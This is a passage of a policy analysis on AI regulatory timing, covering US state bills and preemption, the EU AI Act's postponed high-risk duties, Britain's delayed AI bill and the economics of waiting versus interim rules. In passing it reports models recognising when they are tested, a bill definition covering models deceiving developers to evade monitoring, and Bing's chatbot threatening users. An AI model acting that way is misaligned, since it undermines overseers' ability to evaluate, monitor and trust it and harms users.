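California, New York and Illinois regulated frontier developers, while most of the prominent bills that Florida and Virginia postponed concerned how people and companies use AI. Fear of the summer's House bills should have had the opposite effect, making legislators more reluctant to pass laws on the development of AI models than on the use of AI.

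This comparison is suggestive but not decisive. Florida and Virginia made their decisions before the June draft distinguished between development and use, so they may still have feared a broad ban like the moratorium. The states also differ in many other ways, including which party governs them, although party does not explain why Virginia held back.

#### What the bill counts show

States enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, or about 12 percent, according to a CCIA count reported by Broadband Breakfast. The main federal obstacle that year was a proposed moratorium that failed midyear, and the executive order did not appear until December. Because most bills failed even then, lists of bills that stalled in 2026 are weak evidence that the federal government stopped them.

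CCIA wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, so it has an interest in showing that there are many state bills. Its count comes from an analysis that estimates, based on CCIA's own assumptions, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption. But MultiState, which tracks state legislation, also reports thousands of AI bills over the years and hundreds of new laws, and it found that activity was still increasing in 2026 despite federal opposition.

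State activity on AI is rising, so a nationwide collapse in lawmaking is implausible, but states could still be retreating on the measures that matter most for safety. MultiState notes that most state AI laws are not very substantive, and many create study committees or guidelines for schools. Virginia's licensing bill counts as an enacted AI law, even though it became an instruction to study licensing. Colorado's replacement law also counts, although it removed more safeguards than it added. A useful count would separate out the laws that impose duties on companies and record what each bill required before it was amended.

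The 2027 sessions should make the causes easier to separate. The November plans in Congress suggest that federal law would set a minimum standard, so states have less reason to fear that it will displace stricter rules. The threat to broadband money remains, however. If Virginia postpones its chatbot bills again, that threat or doubts about the bills will be a better explanation than an expected federal law. If Florida's House passes chatbot rules while Congress is still debating its own, that could mean the House no longer expects Congress to act soon, or that its leaders now think a state law would survive. The debate in Florida may show which explanation is right if legislators say what they expect Congress to do.

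## What followed when the EU postponed AI duties and Britain put international agreement first?

US states were guessing what Congress might pass, but the EU already had a binding AI law and postponed part of it. In 2024, Britain's government promised an AI law, but it had not introduced a bill by early December 2026. The prime minister wanted countries to agree on common principles first.

### Why the EU's high-risk duties needed standards

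The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, lending and policing, and safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. Companies that make high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their training data, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Under the original timetable, these duties would have begun on August 2, 2026, for sensitive uses and a year later for products.

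The Act describes the duties in general terms. Training data must be "sufficiently representative", but a company that sells software for ranking job applicants cannot tell how many older applicants its data should include. The EU usually settles such questions through harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows the standard, the law presumes that it has met the matching requirement. It can also meet the requirement in its own way, but then it has to convince the regulator that it has done so.

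In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the AI standards by April 2025. The EU did not adopt the Act until June 2024, so for the first year their experts were writing standards for a law whose text was still changing. They missed the deadline. As of October 2025, they hoped to have the main standards ready in late 2026, after the first high-risk duties were due to begin. Many member states were also late in appointing supervisors and approving the organisations that would certify some systems.

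### The move to fixed dates

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed amendments that would start the high-risk duties only when standards or other support tools were available. Once the Commission confirmed that companies had enough support, the duties would begin six months later for sensitive uses and 12 months later for products. Without that confirmation, they would begin on December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for products.

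Parliament and the Council kept the two final dates but removed the mechanism for starting earlier, because both wanted to give companies legal certainty. With a floating date, a company that needed a year to prepare would have had to start before it knew its deadline, or risk being late. Companies would also have had a reason to lobby the Commission not to declare the standards ready, and some of the experts writing them are employed by companies that will have to comply with the duties.

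Legislators chose the certainty of a fixed date and gave up the chance of earlier protection. If the Commission had confirmed in mid-January 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties would have applied to hiring software that July. Now they will not apply until December 2027, even if the standards are ready much earlier.

| Duty | Original start | Commission's proposal | Law since July 2026 |
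|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2, 2025 | No change | No change |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change | No change |
| High-risk: sensitive uses | August 2, 2026 | Six months after confirmation, by December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk: products | August 2, 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, by August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
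| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | None | December 2, 2026 |

Parliament approved the agreed text of the amendments on June 16, 2026, and it entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. Some companies had apparently stopped preparing when the Commission published its proposal, taking the risk that legislators would not finish on time.

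### What still applied in the meantime

The EU did not postpone the duties that matter most for frontier developers. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, although they have until August 2027 to do this for models already on the market by then. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The start date for the Commission's power to enforce these duties also stayed at August 2026.

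These duties also began without harmonised standards, and the Commission relied on the Code of Practice instead. It could have tried something similar for high-risk systems, because the Act lets it write its own specifications when standards bodies fail to deliver, under certain conditions. Writing them would have taken time, but the Commission knew by spring 2025 that the standards were late.

While postponing some duties, legislators added a new one. The text in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) bans AI systems made to produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and its provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. The recitals, which explain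 the law's purpose, mention filters and training the system to refuse, and tie adequacy to the state of the art. Legislators were therefore willing to make companies work from a general description of what was required when they thought a harm was urgent. This was easier for one well-understood harm than for the full range of harms AI can cause in hiring or medicine.

Older laws gave some protection to people affected by high-risk systems. If an automated system rejects a job applicant in January 2027, discrimination law still applies to the employer, and data protection law generally entitles the applicant to ask for a human to review a fully automated decision. But the AI Act does not yet require the software company to check its training data for bias or build in logs. The applicant may therefore have a right to sue but little evidence to use in court.

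### Was the EU right to delay?

Delay was easiest to justify where a company could not comply at all. Some products need a certificate from an approved organisation before they can go on sale, so even a safe product may have to wait if member states have not approved enough of these organisations. The legislators also said that delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. A company working from the Act's general wording could spend heavily and then find that the standard required something else.

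This argument is weaker for most sensitive uses, because companies can generally assess those systems themselves without a certificate. Before the standards were ready, they could also have begun some of the work, such as keeping records and assigning people to oversee decisions. The EU nevertheless postponed all these duties together.

The Commission estimated that its whole package, which did much more than change the dates, could save between €297 million and €433 million. It did no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were no policy options worth comparing. But it could have considered a shorter delay, or postponing only the duties that depended on certificates. The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, since the requirements would stay the same. It overlooked the people whose job or loan applications a system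 will decide before the requirements apply.

Some of the loss in protection will last beyond 2027. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2030.) The postponement gives companies 16 more months to bring sensitive systems to market under this exemption. A company with a system nearly ready in autumn 2027 will have a reason to hurry, as the oil and gas companies apparently did before stricter climate rules.

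Companies that had prepared for the August 2026 deadline lost money because of the delay. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a company that spent €100,000 to meet the deadline could have saved about €12,000 by spending it 16 months later. The loss was larger if the company no longer needed the work. For instance, the amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only improves a product's convenience or performance, so a manufacturer that had treated such a component as high-risk may have prepared for duties that will never apply.

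Testing a system for racial bias may require data on people's ethnicity, which EU law normally restricts. To help companies prepare, the amendments let them use such data for this purpose, under strict conditions, before the high-risk duties begin. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that are used in a sensitive area but that they have judged not to be high-risk. The legislators kept this requirement but simplified the form.

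The high-risk duties that the EU postponed were the binding framework itself, not an interim measure, so the delay was not strictly a freeze. The reasoning was similar, though, because legislators held back a general rule until more detailed instructions were available. The delay could also cause freezes elsewhere. Companies may postpone their own safeguards, and a member state that wants to fill the gap may be told, as Italy was over its labelling rule, that the EU has already regulated the matter.

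### Britain's promised bill

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim but did not name a bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would come within the next year. It would have made companies' voluntary agreements on testing their models legally binding.

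The bill did not appear. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay aligned with the Trump administration, and in June 2025 that they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, criticised the government's "wait-and-see" approach in a debate in June 2026. It also reports that on July 16, a minister answering a question in the House of Lords about AI legislation pointed to a bill on "regulation for growth" and to the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

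Andy Burnham's new government appointed an AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on July 20, and soon came under pressure to legislate. In September, the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). They found existing law "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating the regulators. They wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and to stop large developers from passing liability on to the often less powerful organisations that use their systems.

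The next day, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support committee chair Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

On September 23, Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Britain would seek global rules when it chaired the G20 group of major economies in 2027. In a letter to a Commons committee the same day, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and did not mention a bill. Two weeks later, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

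### International principles first

On November 30, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The UK Parliament's *Oral evidence* (2026) records four principles that he wanted other countries to support. First, people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Second, developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should be a force for good, which includes keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

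The government hopes that G20 members will adopt its proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, at their summit in November 2027. When MPs asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill.

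Burnham also gave reasons for urgency. The day before, the AI Security Institute had written to him that it was highly uncertain but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He also told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Business Quarter reports that he acknowledged governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before the summit. He did not identify a law that would let Britain impose them on AI developers.

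The nearest candidate is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament a year after ministers introduced it. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as health and energy, extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. After a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the government also planned an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should cover its own services.

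These powers could limit the damage when someone uses AI to attack a hospital, but they do not govern how a company tests or releases a model. According to Business Quarter, the bill contains ways to add further requirements, and Burnham accepted that it does not fully address the wider challenges of AI.

For frontier models, Britain therefore still relies largely on companies' cooperation. The government has asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons business committee, pointed out one weakness of this arrangement. He told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The government has been more willing to spend money than to impose duties, and it announced another £500 million for testing frontier AI,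 for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

### Does Britain gain by waiting?

Most of the leading developers are American, and a British law might have little influence on how they train their models. International rules would be harder to avoid and would spare companies from meeting different demands in each country. Britain may also find it easier to bring together governments that disagree about regulation, including the United States and China, if it does not legislate first.

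But Britain does not face the risk of preemption that US states do, because a G20 agreement would not override a British statute. At worst, Parliament would have to amend its own law. The earlier threshold for companies can be adapted to this choice. If a law costs 100 to pass, interest is 10 percent and the Compact has an even chance of making Parliament redo two-fifths of the work, passing the law a year early is worthwhile if its benefits in that year exceed 27.

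A threshold this low is probably realistic for a narrow bill on incident reporting and independent checks. A British law copying duties already in force in the EU and some US states would be unlikely to conflict with the Compact's principles, and would add little work for companies that already comply elsewhere. But the threshold leaves out diplomatic harm. If the Trump administration treated a British law as an attack on American companies, the damage to trade or to the G20 negotiations could outweigh the benefits of legislating early.

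The wait could also be long. The government told Parliament on November 27 that it would not share its full priorities for the G20 until after the Miami summit, where the United States hands over the presidency (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on a Politico story, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight schedule as obstacles to agreement. Even if the G20 agreed on time and Britain introduced a bill straight afterwards, a bill moving at the pace of the cyber security bill would not become law before late 2028. On December 4 the chair of the technology committee called for urgent regulation because of warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption (Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026)).

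The plan for the Compact gives even less reason to delay the law that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted. The committee was concerned about systems that profile prisoners, single out workers for discipline or recognise faces in public. Burnham's principles are mainly about controlling frontier models, and are unlikely to settle who should compensate a worker disciplined because of a faulty AI system. When the government answered the committee on November 20, six days after its two-month deadline, it emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators. That is a reason not to have such a law at all, whatever the G20 decides.

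When the government announced its G20 plans in September 2026, ministers had already failed for two years to produce the promised bill. The reported reasons were relations with Washington and the wish for a broader bill, so most of Britain's delay was not a freeze. Burnham's position since November 30 is much closer to a freeze, because he has explicitly put national legislation after an agreement he expects later. It still does not meet the strict definition, because the Compact would be a set of principles with no enforceable duties unless governments wrote them into law.

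It is also doubtful that the government would have introduced a bill in 2026 or 2027 even without the G20 plan. If ministers had finished a draft bill and then held it back until the summit, that would be good evidence that they would have introduced it. So far the government has published no draft and has not promised to legislate if the G20 fails to agree, so the bill looks closer to dropped than postponed.

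## When should a government wait rather than adopt an interim rule?

Britain's decision to put international agreement first could be sensible even if it amounts to a freeze. A government, like a company, can gain by waiting, because regulating early may make companies pay for the wrong safeguards. But the government also has to account for the harm to the public while it waits.

The economics of such decisions goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) later restated the argument as a choice between developing and preserving a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state.

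Suppose that developing a piece of land now would yield 2 in the first period and 10 in the second. Preserving it would yield nothing in the first period and then, with equal probability, either 16 or nothing. A planner who compares averages would develop it now for a total of 12, because preserving it yields 8 on average. But a planner who waits to learn the land's value can preserve it if it is worth 16 and otherwise develop it for 10, which averages 13. A planner who waited without learning anything would develop the land in the second period for 10, so the option value is 3. Fisher shows that this is formally the same as the value of postponing an investment.

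### Two kinds of irreversibility

In the land example, waiting protects the environment, but with most safety rules it allows the harm to continue. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) points out that a government then faces two opposing kinds of irreversibility. Companies cannot recover what they spend on compliance, which is a reason to wait, but some of the damage may be permanent, which is a reason to act.

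Pindyck gives the example of a policy that would end emissions of a pollutant at a cost of $2 billion. Companies emit 300,000 tons a year, and 2 percent of the accumulated pollution breaks down each year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year. In ten years the government will learn whether the figure from then on is $10 or $30, with equal odds of each. At an interest rate of 4 percent, acting now would bring benefits of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour it. But the government does slightly better by waiting ten years and acting only if the harm turns out to be $30 a ton. Small changes to the example can make acting now the better choice.

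| Change to the example | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | $87 million |
| Only 1 percent of the pollution breaks down each year | Act now | $162 million |
| Future harm is $0 or $40 a ton | Wait | $506 million |
| The government can recover 90 percent of the cost by reversing the policy | Act now | $98 million |

The government should be more willing to wait when the harm could reach $40 a ton but still averages $20, because it will regret acting now only if the harm proves to be low. This is the counterpart of Bernanke's principle for firms, in which only bad news counts. This reasoning holds only while the average stays the same. If scientists discover a new way for the pollutant to cause a disaster, the average rises too, and the case for acting becomes stronger.

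Pindyck found no general rule for which kind of irreversibility matters more. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the kind that favours waiting is often larger. Pindyck (2006) reviewed models of climate policy in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* and found that those without catastrophes gave some support for moving slowly. Models with catastrophes could favour earlier and stricter action, but only if the chance of a catastrophe depended strongly on how much people polluted. A high risk of catastrophe from AI therefore justifies an interim rule only if the rule would reduce that risk.

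### How long would the interim rule last?

The policy in Pindyck's example is permanent. An interim rule has less time for its benefits to cover its costs, so whether to adopt one depends heavily on when the permanent rule will replace it.

Suppose an interim rule has a one-time cost of 15, including the later cost of switching to the permanent rule, and prevents harm worth 10 a year. Ignoring interest, the harm prevented equals the cost after 18 months. If the permanent rule is one year away, the government should wait, because the interim rule would prevent harm worth only 10. If the permanent rule is three years away, the government should adopt the interim rule, which would prevent harm worth 30, for a net benefit of 15.

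The permanent rule may also never arrive. Suppose officials have promised it in one year, but it has a chance x of failing. If it fails, the interim rule would remain useful for ten years. The interim rule would then prevent 10 + 90x of harm on average. A government that could not revisit its decision should adopt the interim rule if x is above 5.6 percent.

A government that can reconsider has a better alternative, which is to wait a year and adopt the interim rule only if the permanent one has failed. It would then lose only the first year of protection. If x is the chance that the permanent rule fails, waiting is worth 75x on average and acting now is worth 90x − 5, so the government should act now only if x is above one in three. If x is between 5.6 percent and one in three, waiting is right only if the government would actually adopt the interim rule a year later. By then, the rule's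 supporters may have left office or moved on to other issues.

Permanent rules also seldom fail on a clear date. More often, officials set a new deadline. If the rule is always a year away, a government that trusts each new date will keep waiting, and after three years it will have given up protection worth 30 to avoid spending 15. The federal menu rule took eight years to apply, though no single postponement was much longer than a year.

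Planning on the promised date can be a mistake even when that date is the most likely one, because rules are more often late than early. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the permanent rule arrives in one year as promised, and a 40 percent chance that it takes three. The average wait is 1.8 years, so the interim rule prevents 18 units of harm on average, for a net gain of 3. Waiting a year and acting only if the permanent rule is late would gain only 2 on average. A government that looked only at the promised date would wrongly decide to wait, so it would do better to check how late similar rules have been.

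Irreversible harm can outweigh all of this. If the interim rule also cut the yearly chance of a permanent loss of 1,000 by one percentage point, it would be worth another 10 a year, and the government should adopt it even for a single year. If it cut that chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would be worth another 0.1 a year, and the government should still wait. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, cites forecasts of extreme AI risks whose 25th and 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100, as these two reductions do.

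### The case for waiting on frontier AI

Perhaps the best reason to wait is that nobody can yet measure the risks well. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing in part that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues more narrowly that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes all three to argue against them.

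Bengio and colleagues report that testing models before release has become harder, because models more often recognise that they are being tested. An interim rule that let companies release any model that passed a particular test could therefore reassure the public about a dangerous model. In the worked example, such a rule might prevent 2 units of harm a year instead of 10, and would then take more than seven years to break even.

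Early rules can also conflict with each other and with the later rule. Companies can cope fairly easily with laws that set different deadlines for reporting incidents, but it would cost them much more if two governments required different tests or auditors.

The third reason to wait is that an early mistake can become permanent. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress required new oil tankers to have double hulls, and shipowners had to refit or retire older ones by 2015. The law allowed the Coast Guard to consider equivalent designs, but the Coast Guard had not accepted any by the time Dikos and Sgouridis wrote *Double Hull Phase-In in the Maritime Industry*. They argue that lawmakers missed the chance to encourage designs that might have been cheaper and more effective. An interim AI rule that named one safeguard could have a similar effect, especially once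 auditors had built a business on checking it.

But Dikos and Sgouridis also found that a government should act earlier when most of the damage comes from rare, extreme events. Three percent of tanker accidents accounted for 95 percent of the oil spilled in accidents. Their study is therefore a better argument against prescribing a single technology than against regulating early.

The history of AI somewhat supports waiting. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called in an open letter for a pause on giant AI experiments. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, think the letter looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. They wrote this in June 2026, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Burnham described to MPs in November. A few years without a disaster are also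 little evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded.

Some politicians and companies also argue that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that any lead won by dropping safeguards would be brief, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. This is a good answer to the claim that deregulation brings lasting security, but it also weakens the case for a national interim rule. If foreign developers are only months behind, a rule that applies only to domestic developers will prevent less harm.

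### The case for acting first

AI can change a great deal while a government waits. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By December, agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March.

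If more capable models do more harm, the worked example understates the loss from waiting. Suppose the harm that the interim rule would prevent doubles each year, from 10 to 20 to 40. The rule's benefits would then match its costs after 15 months instead of 18, and over three years it would prevent 70 of harm instead of 30. However, rapid change also makes rules outdated. A rule that listed today's dangerous abilities might prevent 10 of harm in its first year and almost none in its third. A duty to report serious incidents should stay useful longer, because it does not depend on what a particular model can do.

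A government deciding whether to wait has to compare how quickly harm could develop with how quickly it can learn. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that in climate policy, waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action. Frontier AI looks closer to the second case. According to Bengio and colleagues, capabilities are improving rapidly but evidence about the risks is slow to emerge.

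Some of the possible harms are also irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, nobody can reliably recall them. But a company can correct a chatbot that gives bad tax advice and compensate the customer, so irreversibility is a much stronger reason for early rules on security than for early rules on everyday errors. Technical choices can become permanent too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the early internet as an example of how initial design decisions can persist even after risks emerge.

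#### Learning by running a rule

Delay has option value only if the government learns something in the meantime, as the OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Casper and colleagues doubt that governments will learn much about AI by waiting, because companies control most of the evidence. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies even have a reason not to write down the dangers they find, since opposing lawyers could use the documents in court.

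Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers work, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the evidence.

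A reporting duty provides the strongest argument for acting early. If a government repeals the duty, companies can stop most of the spending at once, much as in the version of Pindyck's example where the government could recover 90 percent of the cost. The duty also gives the government information that it would not get by waiting.

Casper and colleagues underestimate the burden of process rules. The paperwork for registering a model is probably a minor burden, but their list of 15 measures also includes independent risk assessments, which need scarce specialists. Companies might also file reports that reveal little, as in the symbolic compliance that Deng and colleagues describe.

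The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani and co-authors also called for a registry and incident reporting, but did not specify what regulators should do about either. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which consists largely of process rules.

#### A limit on speed

A government can also cap how fast a company may scale up a technology, and raise the cap as evidence arrives, instead of banning the technology or leaving it alone. Koh and Sanguanmoo study such a cap, assuming that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than the public. If even such a company chooses to go slower than the cap allows, the public is at least as well off as if the company had gone right up to the cap. They prove that this policy gives the public the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk.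 Under their assumptions, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a rule under which developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the risks turned out to be small, such a limit would do more harm than a reporting duty, because it would also delay the benefits of AI. Its value also depends on what people do with the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that uses the same computing power for safety research and for building more capable systems, without knowing how productive the safety research will be. If that research yields little, the delay improves safety only slightly.

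Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be or how a government would enforce it. A regulator would need reliable information from companies to set that limit, which is another reason to start with process rules.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Several of the disagreements are about checkable facts, such as how late similar rules have been, how much compliance work companies would have to redo, and whether tests are getting better at detecting dangerous behaviour. A year of incident reports would also help show whether a reporting duty produces useful evidence.

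The chance of a catastrophe is a factual question too, but evidence is unlikely to settle it soon. In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are not meaningful, because there are no past data to check them against. A government that agrees still has to decide what to do. One way is to judge policies by their worst outcome, as Koh and Sanguanmoo do, but that is a choice about how cautious to be, not a finding about AI.

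In disputes about the burden of proof, those who want strong evidence before governments act tend to worry more about needless rules, while Casper and colleagues worry more about harm that nobody prevented. Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation, and that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. This is a reason to check the article's claims carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

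The weight people give to the future is also partly a matter of values. Pindyck calculates that a benefit of $100 a century from now is worth about $14 today at a discount rate of 2 percent, but only $2 at 4 percent. Interest rates are some evidence of which discount rate to use, but they cannot determine how much people today owe to people living a century from now.

People can also agree on every number and still disagree about what to do. Suppose two officials accept that an interim rule would cost AI developers 15 and would prevent 10 of harm to the public before the permanent rule arrives in a year. One gives both figures equal weight and prefers to wait. The other wants to adopt the interim rule because she thinks harm to people who never agreed to the risk should count double, as 20. More research on AI would not resolve their disagreement, but a better estimate of the date might.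 If they learned that the permanent rule was three years away, both would adopt the interim one.

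## How can a coming framework be written so that interim measures continue?

The people who write a permanent rule can influence what states and companies do before it applies. Each clause addresses only some causes of delay, and some causes lie outside the framework. Virginia's legislators, for instance, would still worry about losing broadband money unless Congress also stopped the administration from withholding it.

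### Which state laws survive?

A federal floor removes a state's main reason to wait for Congress, because the state can pass a stricter law without losing it later. The act only has to allow states to adopt more protective requirements. The drawbacks are that companies may have to follow several sets of rules, and courts have to decide which state rules are stricter than the federal ones.

It can be difficult to tell whether a state law is stricter than a federal one. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June 2026 House draft defined a "critical safety incident" more broadly than the state laws in one respect, because it did not require anyone to be harmed. The draft was narrower in another respect, because it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. A state law with the older definition would be neither stricter nor weaker overall. Congress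 could avoid the comparison by letting both laws apply unless a company cannot comply with both.

If Congress wants a ceiling on state AI rules, it can limit the ceiling to subjects on which it imposes its own duties. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this one-to-one preemption, and Business Software Alliance's *Preemption With Precision* (2026) proposes much the same principle on behalf of the software industry. A federal law on safety audits would then displace only state laws on safety audits. States would have no reason to delay their other AI bills, though they could no longer improve on the federal audit requirements.

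A narrow ceiling helps only if legislators can tell which laws it blocks. The June draft of *The Great American AI Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute uses this phrase, and that courts interpreting similar phrases have looked at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let the state do. A state law on chatbots might be struck down for the same reason if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

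*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the newsletter Out of Control, says that Bullock repeatedly writes "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". The draft defines a model as a set of weights, and most companies that build AI products never train one. Idaho's chatbot law, which Bullock thought might be at risk, applies to companies that offer chatbots to the public. They can comply by using filters, disclosures and account settings.

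The reply is convincing about Idaho's law and probably about most laws on AI products. But Out of Control concedes that it is not obvious what would happen to a law that companies could obey only by changing how they train a model. A legislator with such a bill might have to wait years for a court to decide. Congress could shorten the wait by listing the laws it means to displace, but the list would miss future laws that raise the same question.

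#### Protecting laws that already exist

Congress can also impose a ceiling but exempt state laws passed before a certain date, which gives states a reason to act early. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states from taxing internet access but let those that already did so continue, and the exemption lasted until 2020. Such a clause leaves companies with different rules in different states for a long time and may encourage states to rush out poor laws before the cut-off.

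If Congress protects only laws passed before the federal bill was introduced, states that first hear of the bill that day gain nothing by hurrying to pass their own. A cut-off on the day the act becomes law would encourage more early action. SB 53, by contrast, has a cut-off that precedes its enactment. It displaces rules that cities and counties adopted on or after January 1, 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The governor signed it almost nine months after that date.

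Congress could also replace the state laws but keep their content. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026 that called for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A state that legislated early would then have shaped the national rule, and companies that had prepared for the state law would lose little. But Congress would be adopting the states' first attempts, and if it also imposed a ceiling, the states could not improve them.

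#### Waivers

A waiver gives a state federal permission to exceed a ceiling. It is most useful to a state that has an unusual problem or strong evidence of harm and would otherwise have to wait for a federal agency to act.

The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California can apply for a waiver and other states can then copy its standards. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards instead of 50. More than a dozen states adopted California's stricter rules, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a Center for American Progress report. A similar clause for frontier AI could let one state set stricter rules and others copy them, though the remaining states would resent having to choose between two sets of rules they did not write.

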